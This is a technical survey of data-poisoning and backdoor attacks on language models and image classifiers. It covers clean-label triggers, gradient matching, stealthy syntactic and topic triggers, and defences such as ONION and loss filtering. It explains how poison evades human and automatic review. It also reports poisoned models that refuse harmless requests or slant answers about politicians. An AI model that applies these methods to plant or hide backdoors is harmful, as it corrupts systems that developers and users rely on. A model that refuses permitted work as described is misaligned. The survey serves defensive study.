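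Gan and colleagues asked three outside annotators to pick out the machine-made sentences from a mix of 40 poisoned and 160 clean ones. On film reviews, the annotators scored 56.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, compared with about 45 for tossing a coin. They scored 81.2 for an attack that inserts rare words. The synonym swaps were therefore hard to notice, but not impossible.

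Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, built a clean-label backdoor out of many common words. In any collection of labelled text, some words happen to appear more often under one label than another. BITE edits texts that have the attacker's chosen label so that such words become still more lopsided, and the classifier learns to treat them as evidence. Together, the words act as the trigger. The researchers measure how lopsided a word is with

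$$z(w) = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n_w}}$$

where $n_w$ is the number of texts containing the word, $\hat p$ is the share of those with the chosen label, and $p_0$ is the share of all texts with that label. If half of all reviews are positive and a word appears in 400 reviews, 240 of them positive, then $z = 0.1/0.025 = 4$.

They compared BITE with two older triggers, a writing style and a sentence structure, using correct labels throughout and poisoning 1% of the training examples. The success rates were:

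| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 17.0% | 55.3% | 20.8% |
| Sentence structure | 30.9% | 78.3% | 33.2% |
| BITE, attacker sees only their own examples | 32.3% | 63.3% | 30.9% |
| BITE, attacker sees the whole training set | 62.8% | 79.1% | 47.6% |

Much of BITE's advantage depends on access to the whole training set, which an outside contributor may not have. Human raters found BITE's examples a little more suspicious than those with the style trigger, which was the weakest attack in the table.

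CUBE, a detector that looks for training examples with unusual representations, had no effect on BITE when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled. The attack's success rate stayed at 66.2% in a test with 5% of the examples poisoned. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples have unusual representations only when they are mislabelled. Their own defence, which deletes words with a high $z$ from the training set, reduced the rate only to 56.7%.

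### Correct and wrong labels in instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons of poisoning with correct and wrong labels, in instruction-following models. They fine-tuned open models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, five of which they poisoned. The trigger was a name, and the payload was a favourable label (positive, harmless or not offensive, depending on the task) for any text that mentioned it. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, inserting the name into texts that should have received an unfavourable label.

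The wrong-label version used negative texts labelled "positive". The correct-label version used a search for positive texts that contained the name several times and that a surrogate model mistook for negative. These two conditions make $x_T(1-p)$ large. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training examples, the payload appeared in 92.8% of tests with wrong labels and 55.6% with correct labels. The rate with correct labels rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400, still below the rate for 100 examples with wrong labels. The smallest model was harder to poison, and 100 correctly labelled examples made the payload appear in 24.8% of tests.

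Many of the texts the search found had wrong labels in the original datasets, and the researchers removed these texts by hand. A wrong label is therefore not proof of an attack, and a reviewer who finds one may attribute it to carelessness. Most of the remaining examples were only marginally positive. One was just a greeting to the person named, and few reviewers would bother to dispute its label.

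As a defence, Wan and colleagues tried discarding the training examples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the training set got rid of half the poisoned examples and, after retraining, cut the attack's success rate to 35.2%. They tested this only on poisoned examples with wrong labels. It might also catch correctly labelled examples that an attacker has picked for being hard to classify, but it was fragile even against wrong labels, which are easier to catch. When they measured the loss after six passes through the data instead of two, the model had learned the poisoned examples, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

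### When each answer is acceptable but the set is slanted

In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, each example is either positive or not. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) deals with free-text answers. It counts a poisoned answer as clean if it is grammatical and makes sense as a response to the question, which is a looser standard than being correct.

Suppose someone asks how to make good tea, and the answer is sound but recommends boiling the water in a Brindlewick kettle. No reviewer would reject that answer on its own, but if 500 of the 50,000 answers in a training set recommend the same kettle, together they teach the model to advertise it.

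The paper's method, AutoPoison, automates this. A second language model writes answers with the desired slant, and the attacker pairs them with the original, unaltered questions. The team poisoned 1% to 10% of a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples. One version of the attack inserted the name of a fast-food chain into answers, and the other taught the model to refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. Neither used a trigger. The models learned both behaviours, and larger ones mentioned the chain more often. One model included the chain in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Another, trained to refuse, said it could not explain in detail how aeroplanes fly.

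The team's measurements show how the slant escapes checks on individual answers. Average perplexity was 3.90 for the original answers, 4.86 for answers that mentioned the chain, 3.68 for refusals, and 7.38 for answers with a stock phrase inserted by hand. A filter for garbled text would therefore rate the refusals as more natural than the originals. The team also used MAUVE, which scores how closely one collection of texts resembles another, with 1 for a perfect match. The answers that mentioned the chain scored 0.80 against the originals, and the refusals scored 0.34. The refusals were clearly abnormal as a collection, but a defender usually has no untouched originals to compare them with.

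*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes such poison as hard to detect by manual inspection, but supports this with automatic scores rather than human review. The claim is plausible for a passing mention of a brand. It is less plausible for the refusals, because a reviewer would probably mark a refusal to name the largest American state as a bad answer, however well written. In both versions the unwanted behaviour is present in the text. A later section covers preferences transmitted through text in which no reviewer could find them.

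### What correct labels cost the attacker

Researchers often describe clean-label attacks as stealthier but weaker. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on defending image classifiers, calls the weakness of one such attack "a cost of the increased inconspicuousness". The comparison by Wan and colleagues supports this view, and results for the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews support it more loosely. The trigger succeeded 98.1% of the time with wrong labels in tests by Gan and colleagues. With correct labels, it succeeded 49.9% of the time in tests by Gupta and colleagues, even with 5% of the examples poisoned. The teams may have used different poison rates, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

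More recent measurements suggest that clean-label attacks are weak partly because they use unsuitable examples. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) poisoned 2% of the training examples by adding triggers to correctly labelled texts. They tested 48 combinations of four existing triggers, three datasets and four types of classifier. The average success rate rose from 42.2% with randomly chosen texts to 67.7% with the texts that a surrogate model was most likely to misclassify, usually with little change in accuracy on clean text.

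Some of that improvement is an artefact. In six of the random-choice combinations, the attack's success rate was zero and the classifier's accuracy on clean text was either 49.9% on a two-class task or exactly 86.0% on the hate-speech data. Those look like failed training runs, in which the classifier gave every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the average success rate still rises substantially, from about 48% to about 68%, but the results vary widely. On long film reviews, choosing the hardest texts raised the success rate of one word trigger from 6.5% to 93.9% with one classifier and left it at about 5% with another.

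Kirci and Gursoy did not run the same attacks with wrong labels, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the gap has closed. Their classifiers are also small by current standards, and they leave generative models to future work. The evidence suggests that correct labels make an attack weaker for a given number of examples, and that attackers can recover some of the loss by using better examples or more of them. Both methods leave traces in the data, because more examples make the trigger more frequent and hard examples should rank high in a screen based on loss. However, a reviewer who checked those hard examples would find their labels correct.

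An attacker who controls training can also change the loss function. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) added a term that makes the model concentrate on the trigger, which strengthened attacks with either correct or wrong labels.

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 90% accuracy in identifying backdoored models that process both images and text. Like earlier work on such models, it focuses mainly on attacks that change labels, so the figure may not hold for correctly labelled poison.

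## Gradient matching and text that never states its target

Someone who notices that a model praises every Brindlewick kettle can search its training data for the name and read the results. This search can also find the clean-label backdoors in the previous section, because they all put the trigger in the training data. With gradient matching, an attacker can leave the trigger out by working out how a forbidden example would change the model's weights, then making other examples that change them in nearly the same way.

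### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In its general form, poisoning is one optimisation problem with another inside it. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $P$ the poison. The attacker's loss $L_{\text{att}}$ is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The attacker then has to solve

$$\min_{P}\; L_{\text{att}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

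The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which finds weights that fit the data. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of data. For the kettle, $L_{\text{att}}$ could be the average loss on a few dozen scathing Brindlewick reviews labelled "positive". The attacker uses those reviews only to measure progress and never puts them in the training set.

Finding the best poison exactly takes a lot of computation because the poison affects the attacker's loss only through the finished model, so comparing two candidate sets of poison means training two models. A gradient would show how to improve a candidate, but computing one means tracing the effect of each pixel or word through every step of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the straightforward way of doing this would take terabytes of storage even for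 a toy model that recognises handwritten digits.

Attackers can reduce computation by looking only a few training steps ahead. MetaPoison, a 2020 method, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Witches' Brew* that it still needed as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the training set.

Engstrom and colleagues have since made exact gradients more practical. Their program can compute them for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. It saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the steps in between as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores roughly $k \log_k T$ states and takes about as much computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, where the user chooses $k$. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that is about 30 saved states and the computation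 of four training runs. The gradients were often infinite for standard training procedures, so the researchers also had to design smoother training procedures.

Poisoning CIFAR-10 with this method cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%. A victim would notice a drop that large. Each exact gradient is also computed for one particular training run with a known order of examples, and an outsider would not know the victim's order. Attackers therefore still have reason to use an approximation.

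### Why aligned gradients teach the target

Suppose there is one example that the attacker wants the model to learn but can't put in the training set, such as a scathing Brindlewick review with the label "positive". Call it the target, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of its loss. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of a poisoned example. A training step on the poison moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_p$, and for a small step the target's loss changes in proportion:

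$$L_t(\theta - \eta\, g_p) \approx L_t(\theta) - \eta\; g_p \cdot g_t$$

The dot product $g_p \cdot g_t$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, the step lowers the target's loss, even though the model has never been trained on the target.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the target's gradient is $g_t = (3, 4)$, and the poison's gradient is $g_p = (4, 3)$. The dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is $24/25 = 0.96$. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the poison reduces the target's loss by about 0.24. A step on the forbidden target itself would reduce it by about 0.25, so the poison achieves 96% of that reduction. An example with gradient $(4, -3)$ would have no effect on the target's loss, and one with gradient $(-4, -3)$ would raise it by about 0.24, cancelling the poison's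 effect.

The calculation is the same for a model with billions of weights. But each training step averages gradients over a batch, so the poison also has to outweigh any clean examples that push the target's loss back up.

Geiping and colleagues look for poison that makes the cosine as large as possible, which is why the method is called gradient matching. They match direction and not length because the length of gradients varies greatly during training. However, a poisoned example with a short gradient has little effect even when its direction matches. One with gradient $(0.4, 0.3)$ also has a cosine of 0.96 with the target, but it changes the target's loss by only $-0.024$. Correctly labelled examples tend to have short gradients, for the same reason that a model learns the kettle's name so slowly from a glowing review.

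The approximation covers one small step from one set of weights, but training takes thousands of steps. Geiping and colleagues proved that the target's loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough and the training gradient keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the target's gradient. An attacker can't guarantee the second condition, because they fit the poison to the weights of a single surrogate model. In the researchers' tests, the average cosine between the two gradients still stayed positive throughout the training of a poisoned network, whereas in a clean network it turned negative after an early phase.

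### Witches' Brew and image classifiers

*Witches' Brew* gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one suitcase as safe. The attacker can't alter the scanner's picture of the suitcase, but can slightly alter some pictures of safe luggage in the training set. Their labels remain correct, and the changes are hard to see. The sum of the altered pictures' gradients points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the suitcase's picture with the label "safe".

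The victim in these experiments trained a new network from random weights, a setting where feature collision does badly. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, gradient matching made a standard network misclassify the target 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for the feature-collision formula. These rates are averages over ten targets, with eight networks each. On a public benchmark of 100 fixed cases, which allows only fainter changes to the images, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time, and none of the four earlier attacks listed exceeded 4%.

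The method is also fast enough to use on large datasets. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues poisoned one image in 2,000 and the attack succeeded 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

Success depends heavily on how well the attacker predicts the victim's training. Developers often use data augmentation, such as randomly cropping and flipping images during training. The CIFAR-10 attack succeeded every time without augmentation. When the victim used augmentation, the attack succeeded 91.25% of the time if the attacker had allowed for it and 32.5% if not. The opposite mistake is just as damaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, found that the success rate of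 gradient matching fell from 82.4% to 12.1% when the attacker prepared for augmentation that the victim didn't use.

An unfamiliar network design also weakens the attack. In the benchmark, poison prepared on one design succeeded 45% of the time against the same design and 8% of the time against an older one called VGG11. Including VGG11 among the surrogate models raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. In five runs with one target, the attacker's label was always among the model's five most likely answers, but it was the top answer only once.

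The suitcase would also have to look the same in the scanner's image as in the attacker's. Chen and colleagues tested this with photographs of a car from all sides. Poison prepared from a single photograph worked mainly on views from similar angles. The attack did much better with ten photographs from different angles, reaching 82.4%.

Their own version of the attack matches the length of the gradients as well as their direction, which raised the success rate to 90.1%. Saving every training image as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, cut that rate to 0.07%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 83.6%. Reducing the number of colour levels cut the success rate to 2.5% and lowered accuracy only to 89.3%. The poison seems to depend on a delicate pattern of pixels that these changes destroy.

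Geiping and colleagues found defences less effective. Filters that look for unusual representations did little better than random guessing, because the representations of poisoned images were spread out like those of clean ones. They also tried differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise to the gradients. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

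### A trigger that is absent from the training data

*Witches' Brew* makes a network misclassify one chosen picture. In 2022, Souri, Fowl and colleagues turned the method into a backdoor in *Sleeper Agent*. (The better-known *Sleeper Agents*, from 2024, is a different paper, about language models.) The trigger in *Sleeper Agent* is a small coloured patch. The researchers add the patch to pictures from one class and compute the average gradient that would teach a network to put them in another class. They then slightly alter correctly labelled pictures that don't contain the patch, so that the gradient from training on them matches that average.

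The success rate rose steeply with the number of poisoned images:

| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Share of the training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% throughout. Souri and colleagues also tested the label-consistent backdoor from the previous section under the same conditions, fading its visible trigger to meet the same limit on changes to the images. That backdoor succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, compared with about 80% for their own attack.

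The attack's stealth is less certain. Souri and colleagues cite evidence that people can spot changes of the size allowed in the main tests. Halving the permitted change reduced the success rate from 85.3% to 37.3%. Poison prepared on one network design worked about 30% of the time on others, and poison prepared on a mix of designs that didn't include the victim's averaged between 54% and 58%. On ImageNet, with one image in 2,000 poisoned, the success rate was 44%.

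Success also varied widely around the average, with the patch fooling the network almost every time for some pairs of classes and only rarely for others. Souri and colleagues warn practitioners not to assume that methods developed on standard image collections will work on their own data.

Of the defences tested, only two cut the attack's success rate to about 15% or less, and both reduced accuracy to between 70% and 73%. A third, which removes images with unusual representations, lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 37.2% of the time.

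### From pixels to words

Gradient matching is hard to apply to text for the same reason as feature collision, which is that there are no intermediate values between two words. The attacker has to replace one token with another, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. Trying every combination is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token passage has about $10^{47}$ possible versions.

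Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, deal with this by swapping one token at a time. They start from a sentence that contains the trigger phrase and the attacker's label. They use a gradient to rank possible replacements for a token, try the most promising ones, and continue until no part of the trigger phrase is left. They judge each replacement by what the attacker's loss would be after one training step. By the approximation above, that loss is lowest when $g_p \cdot g_t$ is largest, so the method optimises nearly the same thing as gradient matching.

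In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a film-review classifier on 67,439 examples and used the title of a film as the trigger. They added 50 poisoned examples, less than 0.1% of the total, none of which contained any part of the title. The classifier then called 49% of negative sentences about the film positive, and its accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the 50 examples did contain the title, the classifier called all of the negative sentences about the film positive.

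They also tried to make a small language model disparage a well-known phone by poisoning the data used to fine-tune it, a set of about 50,000 Reddit comments. When the data included 150 poisoned examples that didn't name the phone, human raters judged nearly 20% of the model's sentences about the phone to be negative. In some of these examples, the search had replaced the phone's name with that of a related company or product and left the insult in place. Part of the effect may therefore have been ordinary generalisation from related names to the phone.

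In the third experiment, a translation model learned to mistranslate the name of a cold drink as that of a hot one. This model was harder to poison, and the researchers had to let the poison examples share one word with the trigger phrase. They needed more than 50 poison examples to see any effect. With 150, counting repeats, the mistranslation appeared in over 40% of tests.

A search for the trigger would miss the poisoned examples in these attacks, but the examples are not clean-label. The poisoned film reviews began as negative sentences labelled "positive", and the token swaps left them garbled but often still negative. Anyone who read one would see something was wrong.

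Finding the poisoned sentences automatically was harder. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences by perplexity and checked the top 622. These contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences, though that was four times as many as chance would give. Real film reviews are also full of odd phrasing, which raises their perplexity. Ranking the sentences by how close their representations were to those of misclassified test sentences worked better, placing 42 of the 50 in the first 1,555. But a defender must already know the trigger phrase to use this method.

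Stopping training early also helped, because the classifier learned its real task faster than it learned the backdoor. The researchers showed this for poison that contained the trigger phrase. A defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its progress, so they can't tell when to stop training.

### Winter Soldier and secret sequences

Wallace and colleagues attacked small models, mostly through fine-tuning. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient matching to the pretraining of language models, for a defensive purpose. In its scenario, Alice publishes a dataset and suspects Bob will train a model on it without permission. She wants to be able to prove afterwards that he did, even if Bob lets her see only his model's most likely next tokens.

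To check whether Bob trained his model on her data, Alice makes up a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and publishes neither. She then writes poisoned passages whose combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret response given the secret prompt. If she instead hid a random sequence in her data and tested whether Bob's model had learned it, Bob could find the sequence by searching his data, or stop his model from repeating training text word for word.

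Because tokens are discrete, the program first represents each position as a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary, with weights it can adjust smoothly by following a gradient. When the weights are good enough, it uses them as probabilities to draw an actual token for each position.

The team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on between 5 and 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The models' scores on seven standard benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of clean models.

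To test a model, Alice enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 likeliest next tokens, supplying the correct earlier tokens as she goes. This is a lower bar than getting the model to write out the response unaided. Because she chose the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that never trained on her data has a chance of $q = 20/49{,}136$, or about one in 2,460, of passing at each position. The number of passes among $n$ tokens then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least $h$ passes by luck is

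$$p = \sum_{i=h}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

This is the p-value, and it limits how often Alice would accuse an innocent Bob. With four secrets of five tokens each, $n = 20$. If 17 tokens pass, $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-55}$. The best result, from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, was $1.09 \times 10^{-55}$. Poison that paired tokens from the prompt and response inside random text gave a much weaker $1.55 \times 10^{-3}$.

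Such tiny p-values are strong evidence that Bob used the data, but they make the attack look more powerful than it is. A model that passes on one token in five gets a p-value of about 0.002, although it has missed most of the response. The same problem affects the tests of transfer between model sizes. The team used four secrets with one-token responses, prepared poison on a model of each size, and trained a 135-million-parameter victim on it. Counting a pass only if the token was among the ten likeliest, they obtained p-values of $8 \times 10^{-4}$, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for poison from the small, medium and large model. The formula gives these values for one, two and three passes out of four. Poison does transfer between sizes, and poison from larger models may well work better, but the only evidence for that trend is that the large model's poison produced two more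 passes than the small model's.

Larger victim models did learn the secrets better. In a test with five-token responses, 20% of the tokens passed in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and all in the largest. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text did not change these figures. That text was the same kind as the pretraining data, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning or safety training.

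In another test, Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison fixed at about 150,000 tokens and increased the middle model's training data from 5 to 20 billion tokens. The share of tokens that passed fell only from 25% to 20%. This fits the finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, although the test used only one secret. In the earlier test, a model of the same size reached 80% at the same starting poison rate, which suggests that some secrets are much harder to teach than others.

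### Why Winter Soldier's poison is easy to filter

The poisoned passages are gibberish made up of word fragments, names and stray symbols. Bouaziz and colleagues ran them through an NVIDIA quality classifier, which rated every one as low quality. Developers commonly use such classifiers to clean pretraining data, so a careful Bob would probably have removed all of Alice's poison without knowing it was there. The team had not tried to disguise the poison and was relying on the volume of training data to hide it.

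They conclude that a perplexity filter would work too, but their evidence for this is weaker. The poison's average perplexity was 8.6, but they give no comparable figure for clean text. They also don't report how many clean documents the quality classifier would discard.

Readable poison would be harder to make. A search limited to fluent text has fewer candidates, so its best alignment can't exceed that of an unrestricted search and will usually be lower. *Winter Soldier* leaves open whether the remaining alignment would be enough to teach a secret.

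The poison sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print also repeats the secret's last few tokens several times, in the same order, although they describe the poison as sharing no run of tokens with the secret. The full sequence never appears, but for that secret the search had partly reproduced the obvious method of putting the answer in the training data.

Alice's proof also depends on knowing Bob's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The poison is a precise sequence of tokens, and a different tokenizer would cut the same text in other places. The first version of *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) assumed that Alice knew the tokenizer and left open whether the poison would work without that knowledge. The 2026 version includes a small test in which Bob used the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model. The poisoning apparently still worked, with an average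 of 59% of the response tokens passing over two training runs and five secrets. However, the statistical guarantee behind Alice's proof no longer held, because a response that is random in one vocabulary is not random in the same way once another tokenizer has cut it up.

Alice's trigger is a string of nonsense that no ordinary user would type, and her payload is a few random tokens. An attacker would want a natural phrase to trigger a meaningful behaviour. The experiments don't show that gradient matching in pretraining could do this, though Wallace and colleagues did it on a small scale in fine-tuning.

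More recent work avoids the token-by-token search by training a language model to write the data. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) train it with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each text but no gradient with respect to its words. The score measures how much training on the text moves a second model towards a chosen goal, which can be anything with a computable gradient. By fine-tuning the second model on the generated text alone, they made the weights of its output layer form a QR code. They present the method as a way of shaping models with synthetic data, not as an attack.

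## Triggers made to look like ordinary language

Gradient matching can keep a trigger out of the training data, but the trigger still has to appear in the input when someone uses the model. A nonsense string is easy to spot there, and a program can delete it before the model processes the text. Attackers can avoid this by choosing triggers that occur in ordinary writing, but these are harder to control.

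### Rare words and the ONION defence

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a pretrained model for others to download and fine-tune. Their triggers were short, meaningless letter combinations that rarely occur in books. With their best method, adding a trigger to a negative film review made the fine-tuned classifier label it positive every time. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's 92.9%. The attack was less effective on spam, perhaps because spam emails contain many other signs of spam, and the version that kept the filter accurate got 57.8% of spam through. The method uses a custom loss function, so the attacker must control training.

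Kurita and colleagues chose rare words as triggers because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where someone would notice, and because later fine-tuning on text full of that word would probably overwrite the backdoor.

Rare words are easy to find because they don't fit the sentences around them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this that checks each input before the model processes it. A separate language model measures the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence, then the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without its $i$-th word. The word's suspicion score is

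$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means the sentence becomes much less surprising without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean text.

Suppose the input is "The kettle boils water marmot quickly", with a perplexity of 310. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
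| The | 335 | −25 |
| kettle | 350 | −40 |
| boils | 365 | −55 |
| water | 320 | −10 |
| marmot | 95 | 215 |
| quickly | 290 | 20 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes "marmot" and passes a normal sentence to the model. The defender doesn't need to know that "marmot" is a trigger, or that the model has a backdoor.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks that insert words or a fixed sentence. It reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one. In a closer analysis of film reviews, ONION deleted the trigger from about three quarters of the poisoned inputs. The attack succeeded on 18.1% of those inputs and on all of the inputs where the trigger remained. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, mostly rare ones, but this seldom changed the classifier's answer.

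Inserting common words at random did not help the attacker much. On news articles, ONION cut the success rate of one such attack from 100% to 13.3%, because a common word inserted at random still doesn't fit its context. Common triggers also reduced accuracy on clean text, as Kurita and colleagues had predicted. In an older type of classifier tested on film reviews, they succeeded only 58.3% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 79.0% to 70.9%, while rare words succeeded 94.1% of the time and left accuracy at 76.9%.

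### Sentence structure and writing style

Qi's group soon found a trigger that ONION could not remove, a rare grammatical structure (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Hidden Killer*). They used a program to paraphrase sentences into that structure. For example, "The kettle whistles when the water boils" might become "When the water boils, the kettle whistles". Every word fits, so deleting one usually makes the sentence more surprising. Even if ONION does delete a word, most of the structure remains. The paraphrased film reviews had an average perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for normal reviews and 302 for reviews with inserted words.

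They attacked BERT, a small language model from 2018, and measured success rates without and with ONION:

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 52.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 81.3% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 36.6% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% → 98.0% | 99.2% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.7% |

Writing style can serve as a trigger in much the same way. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which a program rewrites text to resemble the Bible or poetry while keeping its meaning. In the original tests on BERT, the ONION defence reduced the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 94.6% on film reviews, from 90.7% to 89.2% on hate speech, and from 97.6% to 97.3% on news.

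Structural triggers are also hard for people to notice. Qi and colleagues gave annotators the film-review test that Gan and colleagues used for synonym swaps, on which guessing by coin toss scores about 45. The annotators scored 49.5 on structural triggers and 82.8 on inserted words.

But the annotators judged only the wording, not whether each label was correct. In the tests above, 20% of the training examples were poisoned, and the attack gave them all the attacker's label, whatever the original text said. A reviewer who compared even a few dozen texts with their labels would probably notice. Tests by Gupta and colleagues showed that structural triggers are much weaker when the labels are correct.

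A defender can also rewrite whole sentences. Qi and colleagues translated each film review into Chinese and back. This cut the success rate of rare-word triggers to 49.9%, but the structural trigger still succeeded 91.6% of the time. Paraphrasing every review into a very common sentence structure reduced the structural trigger's success rate to 62.0%. Both defences lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean reviews by more than ten percentage points, and Qi and colleagues considered them impractical. Paraphrasing also requires the defender to guess that the trigger is a sentence structure.

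*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) states that no earlier defence was known to handle structural triggers. These triggers remain a standard test. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses one alongside rare words and a fixed phrase, and still relabels the poisoned examples.

### Topics as triggers

When the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't have to alter anyone's input. Kurita and colleagues had already used the names of five technology companies as triggers, with a success rate of 100%. A company's name fits naturally in a text about that company, so ONION would probably not remove it.

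Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, extended this to free-text answers. The attacker chooses a set of questions $X_t$, such as all those about a certain politician, and an instruction $p$, such as to describe that politician negatively. If $R(x)$ is a normal response to input $x$, the backdoored model $M$ should behave as follows:

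$$M(x) = \begin{cases} R(x \oplus p) & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ R(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x \oplus p$ means the question with the instruction added. To make the poison, another language model answers questions from $X_t$ with the instruction present, and the attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the question and answer. The model under attack learns to answer as if the instruction were there. Yan and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, this is targeted poisoning and not a backdoor, because the trigger is part of what the user means and not a signal added to it.

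They poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, an open model from 2023. ChatGPT then judged how many of the model's answers on each topic were negative:

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, openly told to be negative | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The poisoned model was more negative than a clean model openly instructed to be negative, because Alpaca was poor at following such instructions. The model that wrote the poisoned examples followed them better, and Alpaca copied its answers closely. Only 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%. Poisoning more than 1% of the set had little further effect, perhaps because some questions leave no room for criticism. The quality of answers to general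 questions hardly changed.

The slant did lower the quality of answers about the chosen topic. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4's average rating of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3. Yan and colleagues based a defence on this drop, having ChatGPT rate the training examples and discarding those with low scores. In four of seven settings, this reduced the behaviour the attacker wanted to about the level of a clean model. It worked less well against praise of Biden and against either slant on abortion. Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias barely changed Alpaca's slant. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

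*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied the same three topics but assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the fine-tuning data. It compared topic triggers with triggers made of specific words in Llama 2, an open model from 2023. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. The word triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22, while the two versions of Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.37 and 0.48.

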